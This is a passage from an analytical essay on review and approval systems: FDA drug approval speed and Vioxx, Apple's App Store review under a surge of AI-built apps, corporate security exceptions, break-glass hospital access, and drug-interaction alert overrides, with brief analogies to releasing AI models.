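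Most economists who have written on the subject side with the critics. *Quotations*, a collection on the website FDAReview.org, lists 35 who favoured looser approval and reports only three passages that pointed the other way. But these judgments are not independent, because the list includes Peltzman, Gieringer and others who produced the estimates, and many of the rest relied on their work.

### The 1992 user-fee law

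The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 is a better test than the 1962 law, because it changed the speed of review without formally changing the standard of evidence. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, at first $100,000 for each application with clinical data, and the FDA used the money to hire more reviewers. In return, it agreed to finish reviewing 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve months, later ten. It could still reject an application or ask for more work, and missing a deadline didn't lead to automatic approval as it had before 1962.

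The average time to approval fell from 28.2 months in 1987–92 to 18.6 months in the law's first five years and 16.1 months in the next five. Before the law, it was already falling by about 2% a year. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, used data on 662 drugs to separate the law's effect from this earlier trend. For 284 drugs with sales data, they estimated when each would have reached the market without the law. The earlier sales were worth $18–31 billion to companies and patients combined. At $100,000 per life-year, that equals 180,000 to 310,000 life-years.

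To estimate the harm, they looked at the nine drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of the nine without the law and that none of them had done any good. They then counted the 3,252 deaths reported to the FDA's database of side effects and calculated how much longer these patients would otherwise have lived. The total was about 55,600 life-years, which they called an "extreme upper bound". On these figures, faster approval did three to six times as much good as harm.

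The gain of 180,000 life-years is a sum of money converted into life-years, not a count of extra survival. About $11 billion of that money was company profit. Excluding that profit, patients gained the equivalent of 70,000 to 190,000 life-years. The conversion rate matters as much. Philipson and colleagues also tried $300,000 per life-year, which reduces the total gain to between 60,000 and 103,000 life-years, and the lower figure is barely above their estimate of the harm.

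### How Vioxx changes the answer

A more serious problem with the harm estimate is that it relies on an FDA database to which doctors and patients report voluntarily. One of the nine drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck introduced in 1999 and withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 Vioxx deaths in the database, but few doctors will blame a painkiller when an elderly patient has a heart attack. The FDA warns against using the reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

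In a 2005 study in *The Lancet*, David Graham and colleagues used medical records instead. They compared Californian patients of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente who took Vioxx with patients who took other painkillers, and scaled up the difference to all American prescriptions. They estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks. If 44% of these were fatal, Vioxx killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people. Philipson and colleagues' figures imply an average loss of about 16.2 years of life per Vioxx death, for a total of 627,000 to 998,000 life-years. That is at least twice Philipson and colleagues' highest estimate of the law's total gain.

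Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, disputed Graham's estimate, saying that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model with many assumptions. But about 19,000 Vioxx deaths, half of Graham's low estimate, would be enough to cancel a gain of 310,000 life-years. The original conclusion therefore holds only if even his low estimate is more than twice the true number. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir found that 94% of side effects go unreported for some kinds of drugs. If that were true of Vioxx deaths, the 1,349 reports in the database would correspond to about 22,500 deaths. People probably report deaths more reliably than minor side effects, so 22,500 may be too high, but it is much closer to Graham's range than 1,349 is.

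It is harder to say how many of these deaths the user-fee law caused. Without the law, the FDA might still have approved Vioxx, but later. Suppose slower review would have delayed it by a year, about as much as the average approval time fell. If Merck had still withdrawn it in 2004, the delay would have prevented about a fifth of the harm, or 125,000 to 200,000 life-years. But if the danger had taken just as long to discover after a later launch, the delay would have prevented almost none of the harm.

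| Effect of faster approval | Life-years |
|---|---|
| Gain, at $100,000 per life-year | 180,000 to 310,000 |
| Gain, at $300,000 per life-year | 60,000 to 103,000 |
| Loss from nine withdrawn drugs, reported deaths only | 55,600 |
| Loss from Vioxx, if slower review would have stopped it | 627,000 to 998,000 |
| Loss from Vioxx, if slower review would have delayed it by a year | 125,000 to 200,000 |

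Whether the law did more good than harm therefore depends mainly on what a slower FDA would have done with Vioxx. The evidence supports neither the original finding of a large net benefit nor the opposite claim that the law was a disaster. The estimated losses also leave out whatever good Vioxx did for people in pain.

About 2–3% of the drugs approved in this period later left the market, and that share didn't change noticeably after 1992. A reviewer could look equally accurate before and after such a law and still do far more harm afterward, because the total harm depends heavily on how many people use the worst product it approves. Wrongful approvals also don't always correct themselves. The approval of Vioxx took five years to correct, and the victims were as anonymous as the people who die waiting for a drug.

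### Approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines and extra reviewers can both speed up decisions, but deadlines may do so by leaving less time for careful work. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that the 1992 law caused approvals to pile up just before its deadlines. Drugs approved in these periods were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

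The difference may be large. An earlier study by Carpenter found that drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times as likely to leave the market for safety reasons and two to seven times as likely to receive the FDA's most serious label warning (Harvard News Office, 2008).

One possible explanation is that doubtful drugs take longer to review, so more of them are still waiting when the deadline approaches. Carpenter and colleagues compared similar drugs to try to allow for this, but they acknowledge the usual limits of observational data. They suspect the damage occurs in the last stage of review, when the FDA and the company settle the label and the plan for managing risks. If so, some of the harm came from hurried instructions and warnings for drugs that deserved approval. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged the findings in a comment, *Time Enough for Safety*.

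Other research on speed and safety is divided. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies that found no link between faster review and withdrawals or side effects, and a series of papers by Mary Olson that found more side effects. Carpenter and colleagues say the deadlines could still be worthwhile if the time saved outweighs the harm. Their results are a reason to try speeding up review by hiring more reviewers before tightening deadlines.

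### Drugs that companies never developed

A slow review can also discourage companies from developing drugs, because sales start later while the patent keeps running. Chorniy and colleagues compared the review times of 171 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005 with the number of drugs in development in each disease category in 2006. Their data covered 4,621 drugs in development across 721 categories. In categories where past reviews had taken three months longer, companies had on average one fewer drug in development.

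That would be a strong effect, since the average category had only about six drugs. But some diseases may be hard for both companies and regulators, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody cared about review times. Chorniy and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using the length of each drug's application paperwork, which is sensible but unlikely to capture all of it.

John Vernon and colleagues compared years instead of diseases and found that when approval times fell by 10%, research spending at seven large companies rose by 0.9% to 1.7%. By that estimate, cutting review by three months, nearly a fifth of the average approval time around 2000, would raise spending by only about 2–3%. Drugs in development and research spending are different measures, and Vernon's study had only nine observations, so neither figure is very reliable. Both point in the same direction as Peltzman's,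 however. Slow review probably deters some development, but how much is very uncertain.

### What people use while they wait

All of these estimates compare having a drug with having no drug. Mulligan argues that they leave out what people do when they can't get an approved product, which is often to use something no regulator has checked.

Mulligan's main example is the Covid-19 pandemic. Before vaccines were available, schools closed and about 20% of American adults skipped or delayed care for serious health problems. Mulligan treats these as harmful substitutes for a vaccine. The FDA did not require proof that closing schools was safe or effective. He estimates that a six-month delay to the vaccines would cost the US about $0.47 trillion, counting only deaths. Including the harm from avoiding normal activities raises the cost to between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion, depending on how much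 the economy recovers once vaccines arrive.

The six months are an assumption, not an estimate of how much time the FDA wasted. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020 and received authorisation that December, but much of the time in between was spent on trials that showed the vaccine worked. School districts also decided for themselves when to reopen, and some might have stayed closed for other reasons.

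Mulligan's other example is the painkiller OxyContin. In 2010 the FDA supported replacing it with a version that was harder to crush and therefore harder to abuse. Several studies concluded that many users switched to heroin and later to illegal fentanyl. Mulligan thinks the extra fentanyl deaths far outnumbered any OxyContin deaths prevented, though he notes that changes in law enforcement and technology also helped the illegal market grow.

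Substitution changes the break-even calculation. Suppose people who can't get a product turn to a substitute. If the product would do harm *H* and the substitute does harm *S*, refusing the product prevents only *H* − *S*. When *S* is larger than *H*, refusal makes things worse, even if the reviewer was right about the product's harm.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Delaying an AI model can do harm in the same way as delaying a drug, because people go without its benefits while they wait. But the loss is much harder to estimate for AI. The FDA could calculate how many lives timolol would save because a trial had already measured its effect. No comparable trial shows what millions of people would do with a new general-purpose model. Researchers could also see the drug lag because doctors in Britain were already prescribing drugs that were not yet approved in the United States. When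 a company holds a model back everywhere, researchers have no other country to compare with.

AI models also have much shorter lives than drugs. A drug can sell for 15 years or more, so a one-year delay removes a modest part of its total benefit. If a better model replaces each one within a year, a six-month delay can use up half of a model's useful life. But people can usually keep using the previous model while they wait, in which case they lose only the difference between the two, whereas a patient waiting for the first effective treatment has no earlier one to use.

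The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is who is at risk. Gieringer wanted to let companies sell unapproved drugs with a clear warning, so that patients could decide for themselves. This has some appeal when the person who takes the risk is also the one who hopes to benefit. Gieringer allowed a possible exception for antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that harm other people. A model that can break into well-protected computer systems poses a more severe risk to others, and a warning label doesn't protect the owners of those systems, who never agreed to that risk.

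The lesson of Vioxx applies at least as strongly to AI, since a company can release a model to a huge number of users in a single day. The company can switch off a model on its own servers much faster than Merck could recall a drug, but it can't switch off one whose files people have already downloaded. Before anyone can respond, somebody has to notice the harm. A dramatic failure is easy to spot, but a small increase in something common, such as fraud or faulty software, would be as hard to see as extra heart attacks among elderly patients. User complaints would probably miss most of the increase, as reports to the FDA missed most of the heart attacks. To find it, researchers would need records from people who used the model and from similar people who didn't, like the records Graham and colleagues had for Vioxx in California.

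## What happens to app store review when submissions surge?

Apple reviews every app and update before it appears in the App Store. Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, points out that the store is also the only real way to distribute an iPhone app in most of the world. Weekly submissions rose to two and a half times their 2024 level by late 2026, largely because AI tools let far more people build apps.

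### How Apple reviews apps

Apple's reviewers compare each submission with the company's App Review Guidelines, which cover safety, performance, business, design and law. Software helps by looking for malicious patterns, copies of other apps and suspicious changes in updates. After a rejection, a developer can argue with the reviewer, fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal. Friedman (2026), a word game developer, complains in *The App Store review process needs fixing* that Apple gives no timetable for any of these options.

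The 2025 figures are from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, and the 2024 figures are from Miller's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 7,771,599 | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 1,931,400 | 2,093,244 |
| Share rejected | 25% | 23% |

Apple rejected more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates in 2025, according to *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (Apple, 2026).

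### Why a rejection rate is not an error rate

Nobody can calculate Apple's wrongful-denial rate *f* from its 23% rejection rate without knowing which submissions were harmless. If 23% of submissions are harmful and Apple rejects exactly those, *f* is zero. If only 1% are harmful and Apple catches 90% of them, it must be rejecting about 22% of the harmless ones.

Apple's reasons for rejecting submissions give only limited evidence of how many were dangerous. It cited its performance rules about 1.35 million times and its safety rules about 151,000 times, but one submission can break several rules. The safety count also leaves out some dangers that Apple counts under other headings, such as privacy violations, for which it rejected more than 443,000 submissions.

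Many rejections concern problems that a developer can fix in an afternoon. Caddora's *17 App Store and Google Play rejections in three months* (2026) is a log kept by a single developer who builds apps with AI tools. Seven of its 13 App Store rejections were about the name, words or pictures in the store listing. One rejection was for a name that another app already had, and another was for an iPhone app that didn't work properly on an iPad. These rejections don't seem wrongful, but they mostly took up the developer's time and didn't protect anyone from serious harm.

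Apple approved 387,087 submissions in 2025 after an earlier rejection. The total includes developers who removed something harmful, developers who fixed a spelling mistake, and developers whose app the first reviewer had misunderstood. Only the last group were wrongly rejected in the full sense.

Successful appeals would be better evidence of mistakes, but Apple counts appeals only when it has removed an app from the store or closed a developer's account, not when it has rejected a submission.

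| Appeals in 2025 | Filed | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of an app | 26,305 | 423 | 1.6% |
| Closure of a developer account | 10,127 | 499 | 4.9% |

Apple says most appeals fail because most of these cases involve fraud or illegality. That may well be true, but Apple also judges the appeals, so a low success rate could also mean that it doesn't admit its mistakes.

Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* covers a separate complaints process in the EU. From July 2024 to July 2025, developers filed 48 complaints about removals and account closures, and Apple reversed five decisions. In three cases, the developer had supplied information to address a violation. In the other two, Apple investigated and found evidence for keeping the accounts open, which looks more like correcting an error. Forty-eight complaints are too few to draw much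 of a conclusion about millions of rejections.

To measure *f*, Apple could give a random sample of rejected submissions to experienced reviewers who didn't know the first verdict. Doing the same with approved submissions would estimate the miss rate.

### How a queue grows

Suppose that a small team can review 100 apps a day, working around the clock. Apps arrive at random times, and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision, in days, is

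1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a decision | Apps in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 4 |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 24 hours | 99 |
| 99.9 | 10 days | 999 |

The review takes about 14 minutes in every row, and the rest is waiting. Going from 80 to 99 arrivals a day adds 24% to the team's work but makes the average time 20 times as long. The team can't save idle time for later, so it needs spare capacity to clear the queues that form when many apps arrive at once. Above 100 arrivals a day, the queue keeps growing.

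Delays grow when developers resubmit rejected apps. Suppose the team receives 75 new submissions a day. If nobody resubmitted, an app would spend an average of about an hour in the queue. If 23% of reviews ended in rejection and every rejected app came back, the team would have to do about 97 reviews a day, and an app would spend an average of 12 hours in the queue before final approval, not counting the developer's repair time. Reducing the share that comes back from 23% to 15% would cut those 12 hours to 2.4.

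In a busy system, a needless rejection delays everyone, so clearer rules and more useful rejection messages can shorten the queue without new reviewers.

Apple's queue behaves differently because Apple now receives about 54,000 submissions a day, and at that scale random busy spells mostly average out. Long waits probably mean either that submissions exceeded review capacity for weeks or that reviewers set certain apps aside for a closer look. If a team could review 50,000 apps a day and 54,000 arrived, 120,000 would be waiting after 30 days, and a new submission would wait 2.4 days for a reviewer.

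Putting updates first would shift that delay onto new apps. If updates took up 30,000 of the 50,000 daily reviews, the 120,000 waiting apps would all be new ones, and reviewing them at the remaining 20,000 a day would take six days.

### The surge of 2026

The numbers of submissions that Apple has given at different times show how quickly the load grew.

| Period | Submissions per week |
|---|---|
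| 2024 | nearly 150,000 |
| 2025 | about 175,000 |
| Twelve weeks to early April 2026 | more than 200,000 |
| Twelve weeks to October 2026 | 378,000 |

The first figure comes from Apple (2025), the second is the annual total divided by 52, and the last two come from Apple's replies to journalists.

New apps account for much of the growth. New releases doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads rose by only 2%, according to Sensor Tower data from the *New York Times* cited in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026). Most of the new apps therefore seem to have found few users, so delaying one probably does little harm on average. A late bug fix for a popular app can affect far more people. In an average week of 2025, people downloaded about 930 million apps, while their devices installed about 47 billion automatic updates.

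Developers began to report longer waits early in the year. Tsai (2026) collected complaints from named developers in *Mac App Store Review Times Increasing*. Spencer Dailey wrote that reviews of a Mac app were taking three to five times as long as before, typically five days. Tsai's own update spent a week in review. One team withdrew an app after ten days and resubmitted it, and the next review took 20 minutes, so the queue alone can't explain the delay. Birchler (2026), in *App review needs a reboot*, reports waits from a couple of hours to a couple of weeks and says developers hesitate to cancel a stuck review because the wait might start over.

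The most serious complaints appeared in October, in Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026). Small and mid-sized game studios said that review times had grown from 24–48 hours to several weeks in some cases. One studio had been waiting more than a week for Apple to review five apps, all of which Google had approved for its Play Store within 24 hours. The studios stayed anonymous for fear of damaging their relationship with Apple, so outsiders cannot check their accounts. They had also chosen to complain, whereas a mid-sized studio that the site approached itself had seen no change in review times for updates to its established game.

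The studios agreed that Google's review times had stayed about the same. That suggests a surge in AI-built apps doesn't have to cause long delays, but it doesn't show that Google's review is better. A store can review apps faster by checking less, so a fair comparison would also need the number of harmful apps each store let through.

Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that its average review time over the previous twelve weeks was 1.5 days, and 14 hours for minor updates. It said it had prioritized updates to existing apps, automated more of the work and made it harder to resubmit an app without fixing its problems. It also said some new apps take longer because they need extra scrutiny.

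Both accounts can be true. If 3% of submissions took three weeks and the rest took 0.9 days, the average would be 1.5 days, and more than 11,000 submissions a week would face a three-week wait. An average is a poor measure of a review system when a few long waits cause much of the harm. Apple would answer its critics better by publishing the longest waits, separately for new apps and updates.

Apple's average review time was also 1.5 days in April, when it had about half as many submissions, so it has greatly expanded its capacity. But its claim in May that review had "seamlessly scaled" is too generous. As Tsai points out, Apple used to say it reviewed 90% of submissions within 24 hours, but in April a spokesperson said 90% within 48 hours.

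It is less clear whether the extra speed has made reviews less accurate. One small studio complained to Mobilegamer.biz about rejections that seemed automated, were based on mistaken conclusions, and were made without using the test accounts it had supplied. A few such complaints would be likely at any speed. But accuracy is worth checking, because drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

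In June 2026 Apple also added a rule against apps that "do not add value to the App Store" (9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines against apps that ‘do not add value’*). This can shorten the queue, but reviewers must predict whether an app will be useful, which is much harder than finding malware. Even an app that only 50 people want may be very valuable to them.

### Harmful apps that passed

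Strict review hasn't kept harmful apps out of the store. Friedman links to reports of several scams that Apple approved, including a fake version of the password manager LastPass and a fraudulent cryptocurrency app. In August 2026, Apple removed an app that let people make pornographic fakes of real people, after its makers had advertised it on Meta's platforms (Mendes, *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads*, 2026). In November, it removed the chatbot app Talkie over sexual content, after an outside investigation that also raised concerns about minors (AppleInsider, *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation*, 2026).

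We can't calculate a miss rate from these examples, because we would need to know how many harmful apps Apple stopped and how many nobody has found. But Apple's own figures show that the problem is large. In 2025 it removed 90,608 apps from the store for fraud. Nearly 59,000 apps had used a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer submits a harmless app, such as a calculator, and turns it into a tool for fraud after approval.

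More time per review would do little to stop the bait-and-switch, because the app may be harmless when the reviewer sees it. Many apps also load their content and settings from the developer's server, so their behaviour can change without an update. Friedman concludes that a determined criminal can get through review while an honest developer waits. OpenAI scans approved plugins daily to address the same weakness.

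Friedman's remedy is a programme for trusted developers. Developers with a long record of approved apps could publish updates immediately, and Apple would review them afterwards. Apple would set a deadline for fixing minor violations and pull harmful updates at once. The trusted status would belong to the developer and end when an app changed hands, to stop criminals from buying trusted apps.

Friedman assumes that the base rate among such updates is below the break-even value, *B*/(*B* + *H*). That is plausible for most of them. But *H* is larger for an established app, because automatic updates can deliver a bad version to millions of people before anyone complains. A criminal who steals a trusted developer's account could exploit this. One compromise would be to let trusted developers publish immediately to a small share of their users, then to everyone a day or two later.

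Even a short delay can matter to users. A player with impaired vision suggested a change that would make one of Friedman's games easier to use with a screen reader, but had to wait a couple of days for the finished update. Friedman adds that most users have never heard of App Review, so they blame the developer for slow fixes.

### Apple and the makers of AI app builders

Apple takes a commission on many sales in its store, so it can lose money by approving an app that moves business elsewhere. In the running example, if 0.05% of requests are harmful, an average request does about $25 of harm and $100 of good, so an impartial gatekeeper would approve it. A gatekeeper that added $80 of its own lost revenue to the harm would refuse it. The commission can also bias Apple towards approving a profitable app with an overpriced subscription.

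This conflict of interest became public in 2026, when Apple blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode. Both are "vibe coding" apps, in which a user describes an app in ordinary language and an AI model writes it. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) recounts the dispute, which *The Information* first reported. Apple said it has no rule against vibe coding as such, but cited guideline 2.5.2, which bars apps from downloading or running code that "introduces or changes features or functionality".

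That guideline makes sense for security, because approval means little if an app can download new code the next day and become something else, as the bait-and-switch apps did. An app builder runs new code by design, and a reviewer can't inspect in advance everything its users will create.

Security explains only some of the changes Apple reportedly wanted. Apple was ready to approve Replit if the apps users made opened in an outside browser instead of inside Replit. That makes sense for security, because the new code would then run outside the app Apple had reviewed. Vibecode, however, would probably have had to stop making software for Apple devices. Security is a weaker reason for that demand, because anyone who wanted to put such software in the App Store would still have to submit it for review. Vibe coding apps also compete with Xcode, Apple's own programming tool, and let people build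 apps that never pass through the store.

A third company's app builder, Anything, entered the store in November 2025, and Apple began blocking its updates in December. Co-founder Dhruv Amin then submitted a version that showed users' creations in a web browser, much like the change Apple wanted from Replit. Apple refused that version and removed the app on March 26, according to a report quoted in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (Tsai, 2026). A similar product, Vercel's v0, didn't face the same restrictions.

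Gadget Hacks reports that the company rebuilt the main features of Anything inside Apple's iMessage and publicly accused Apple of being "scared of vibe coding". Apple let the app back in two days later. Replit also settled with Apple, but neither case produced a published standard that other developers could follow.

The evidence is stronger for inconsistent enforcement than for a commercial motive, because reviewers who interpreted a vague rule differently could have produced the same decisions. But Apple's financial interest makes its security arguments harder to believe, even when they are sound, and that interest may be growing. Mobilegamer.biz's *New App Store boss Eddy Cue wants to ‘squeeze additional revenue’* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Apple's new leaders want to make more money from the store. An outside appeals body could help because it would not earn commissions from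 the store.

Replit's app fell from first to third among free developer tools after its last update in January, and the company partly blamed the freeze on its updates. Blocking updates also keeps ordinary bug fixes from existing users, so it can do harm even when the disputed feature should be rejected.

### Lighter checks in the European Union

Since 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let people install iPhone apps from other stores or directly from developers' websites. These apps skip the full App Store review, but Apple must still approve them through a shorter check called notarization, so the system remains default-deny.

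According to Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union*, automated tools and human reviewers in the shorter check look for malware, serious bugs, hidden data collection, false descriptions and content that promotes physical harm. They don't enforce the App Store's other rules on content and commerce. If Apple later finds that an installed app contains known malware, it can stop the app from launching.

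The argument for this system is that it keeps safety checks separate from Apple's business decisions. An app can be a poor fit for Apple's store or its commission without being dangerous. On Macs, where people have long been able to install software from outside the store, notarization is fully automated and typically takes minutes, according to Friedman.

Apple argues that the lighter check exposes people to more fraud, piracy and objectionable content. It warns in its *Update on apps distributed in the European Union* that it can't help with refunds or subscriptions for apps from outside its store. Apple (2026) adds that no marketplace operator watches over apps from a developer's website, so a criminal could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. These concerns are reasonable, but Apple gives no figures for how often such harm occurs. Comparing fraud per download inside and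 outside the store would show how much protection the full review adds.

Distributing apps outside Apple's store is only a partial alternative. From October 2026, Apple charges a 5% commission on digital sales in those apps. A company that wants to distribute from its own website must meet at least one condition, such as an audit by a licensed accountant, venture funding or a million first installs a year. More companies qualify than before, but a hobbyist may not.

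Notarization wouldn't have settled the dispute over app builders, because it also forbids apps to download executable code. The ban applies even where Apple earns much less, which suggests its objection isn't purely commercial, but the evidence is weak because Apple wrote both sets of rules.

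## How do security teams grant exceptions, and what do people do when they are refused?

Unlike Apple, a company that controls which programs its employees may run knows who is asking for an exception and why, so it can grant one to a single person without changing the rule for everyone. Employees who find the process too slow or too much trouble often bypass it.

### From request to removal

Application allowlisting lets a computer run only the programs on an approved list. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, considers this one of the most effective ways to secure a system. Antivirus software is default-allow, so it is weaker against previously unseen malware.

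Suppose an analyst at an insurance company needs a specialist statistics program that isn't on the approved list. In a well-run process, she files a request that says what the program does, which computer needs it and for how long. A named manager signs as the risk owner, the person who answers for the decision. The security team adds a compensating safeguard, such as keeping the program on a machine with no customer data, and sets an end date. On that date, the analyst asks for a renewal, or the team either adds the program to the approved list permanently or removes it from the machine.

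The risk owner matters because a security team deciding alone has the same incentive as the FDA. The team takes the blame for a breach but gets no credit for the analyst's work. A department manager cares about the work but may underestimate the danger to the rest of the company, so the security team should still choose the safeguard.

The end dates on exceptions are easy to neglect. CERT NZ, New Zealand's official source of cyber security advice, recommends a review at least once a year to find temporary exceptions that should be removed or made into rules. A company that grants 20 exceptions a month and never removes any will have 1,200 after five years. If each exception lasts six months and the company renews a quarter of those that expire, the total levels off at 160.

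Good preparation can make many exceptions unnecessary. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) recommends starting in a monitoring mode, which lets every program run and logs the ones that aren't on the list, so that an organisation can estimate its wrongful-denial rate before it starts blocking programs. Software updates often cause wrongful blocks, because an updated program may no longer match its entry on the list. Trusting everything from a known publisher avoids most of these blocks, but it also admits the publisher's old versions with known flaws. The guide also advises administrators to be ready to correct wrongful blocks quickly by hand, and to create a waiver process for unusual cases that the allowlisting product can't handle.

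### Break-glass access

Hospitals need exceptions that take seconds. An emergency doctor treating an unconscious patient may need a record that she doesn't normally have permission to open. Many hospital systems therefore offer "break-glass" access. The doctor sees a warning that the record is restricted, enters a reason and gets access immediately. The system logs who opened the record and when, so that a privacy officer can check afterwards.

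A wrongful denial here may lead to a death, while a wrongful approval exposes someone's private information. By the break-even formula, approving nearly every request makes sense, provided that the later audit deters abuse.

The deterrent weakens as break-glass access becomes routine. If staff use it 20,000 times a month and the privacy office investigates 200 cases at random, someone who looks up a neighbour's record has a 1% chance of being investigated. Investigators can catch more misuse by starting with suspicious patterns, such as staff who open the records of colleagues or relatives. But very frequent use often means that the normal access rules are too narrow, and the hospital should widen them.

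An audit can't undo the harm it finds, so break-glass access suits cases where the possible harm is limited and the hospital can identify who caused it. It would be a bad way to let an AI agent delete a company's only backup.

Industrial control systems, which run machinery in places such as power plants, also can't wait for an approval. Sedgewick and colleagues point out that these systems must keep working even during a cyberattack, so an allowlist that blocks a harmless program can be dangerous. But they run only a few specific programs, which sometimes makes the list easier to write than one for an office.

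### Exceptions that come too late

Ordinary requests can wait, but a long enough wait amounts to a refusal. If approval for a tool takes 10 of a project's 15 working days, two-thirds of the tool's benefit is gone.

*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analyses interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in Britain and the US. One employee described a colleague who got access to his team's systems about four months after joining, when he was about to leave. That request would probably count as approved in the company's statistics.

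Of the 118 employees, 53 said that security measures had blocked their main task, and 43 said they had responded by working outside the official rules. Slow IT support or access procedures had led 38 to make their own arrangements. These counts are only a rough guide to how common the behaviour was, because the employees had volunteered through a company newsletter and the interviewers didn't press them to admit to breaking rules.

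Most of them weren't careless, since 108 said they took active steps to protect the company's information. Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the home-made measures used by employees who think they can't follow the official policy but still want to be safe. Such measures can create false confidence, because employees don't know all the threats. The employees' managers often went along with these measures, since managers also cared more about getting the work done.

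An employee who has found a way around a refusal has no reason to complain, which is a problem for Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that wrongful denials come to light because the person locked out complains. Eight of those interviewed said that the concerns they did report went unnoticed. A security team that hears no complaints may conclude that its rules work well when many people have stopped following them.

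### Why people stop complying

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), the classic study of the subject, is about passwords. It drew on 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, followed by 30 in-depth interviews there and at a construction company. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the true share may be higher because the other half left the question blank.

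Employees blamed the rules. Some said that having to change passwords constantly made them choose simple ones or write them down, so a rule meant to improve security had reduced it. Employees also disagreed with the rules about sharing passwords. Those at the technology company wanted shared passwords for group work, but the company required individual ones, while those at the construction company had to share passwords even for personal information such as email and wanted their own.

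Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle in which security departments see workarounds as proof that users are careless and introduce stricter rules. Those rules take more effort to follow, which causes more workarounds. Getting around one rule also lowers people's respect for the others.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees at two large companies why they did or didn't comply with security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits they saw for themselves and the company. *The Compliance Budget* suggests that managers should treat employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget, because each demand uses up some of it and people stop complying when it runs out.

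On this view, whether an approval step is reasonable depends on how many others a person has to complete. A two-minute form may be fine once a week and intolerable 20 times a day. A pointless review wastes time and also uses up patience that people will need for an important review later.

Seventeen interviews can suggest that people have a compliance budget but can't show how large it is. *Comply or die is dead* provides broader support, with 126 interviews and a survey of 1,256 employees that pointed to conflict with productive work as the main reason for non-compliance. But much of the evidence comes from one research group, since Angela Sasse co-wrote the studies of passwords, the compliance budget and shadow security.

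Punishment is unlikely to stop employees from breaking the rules when so many of them do it. Kirlappos and colleagues note that a company would have to discipline more employees than it could manage, and that unenforced penalties don't deter.

### Warnings that doctors override

An exception can also be so easy to get that the rule hardly matters. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact dangerously, hospital software often shows an alert, which the doctor can usually override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*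 (2024), put the average at 90%.

Many overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. It judged the other 158 inappropriate, and some of those put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides varied from 3.2% to over 90% between studies, so the override rate alone is a poor guide to how many patients were in danger.

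A poorly designed rule can lead doctors to ignore warnings. At one teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. A single combination of blood thinners caused nearly half of the alerts, so refining the rule for that combination could have removed much of the burden. People who supervise coding agents face the same risk of approval fatigue.

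Making alerts harder to override changes what doctors do. In a 2026 hospital study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders only 1%. But making every alert mandatory would also block nearly all the harmless prescriptions that the software flagged by mistake. The study recommends mandatory alerts for drugs that a patient must not take and reminders for low-risk problems. It is less certain whether such changes make patients healthier, because only five of the 44 studies in the 2025 review measured clinical outcomes.

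### Unapproved AI at work

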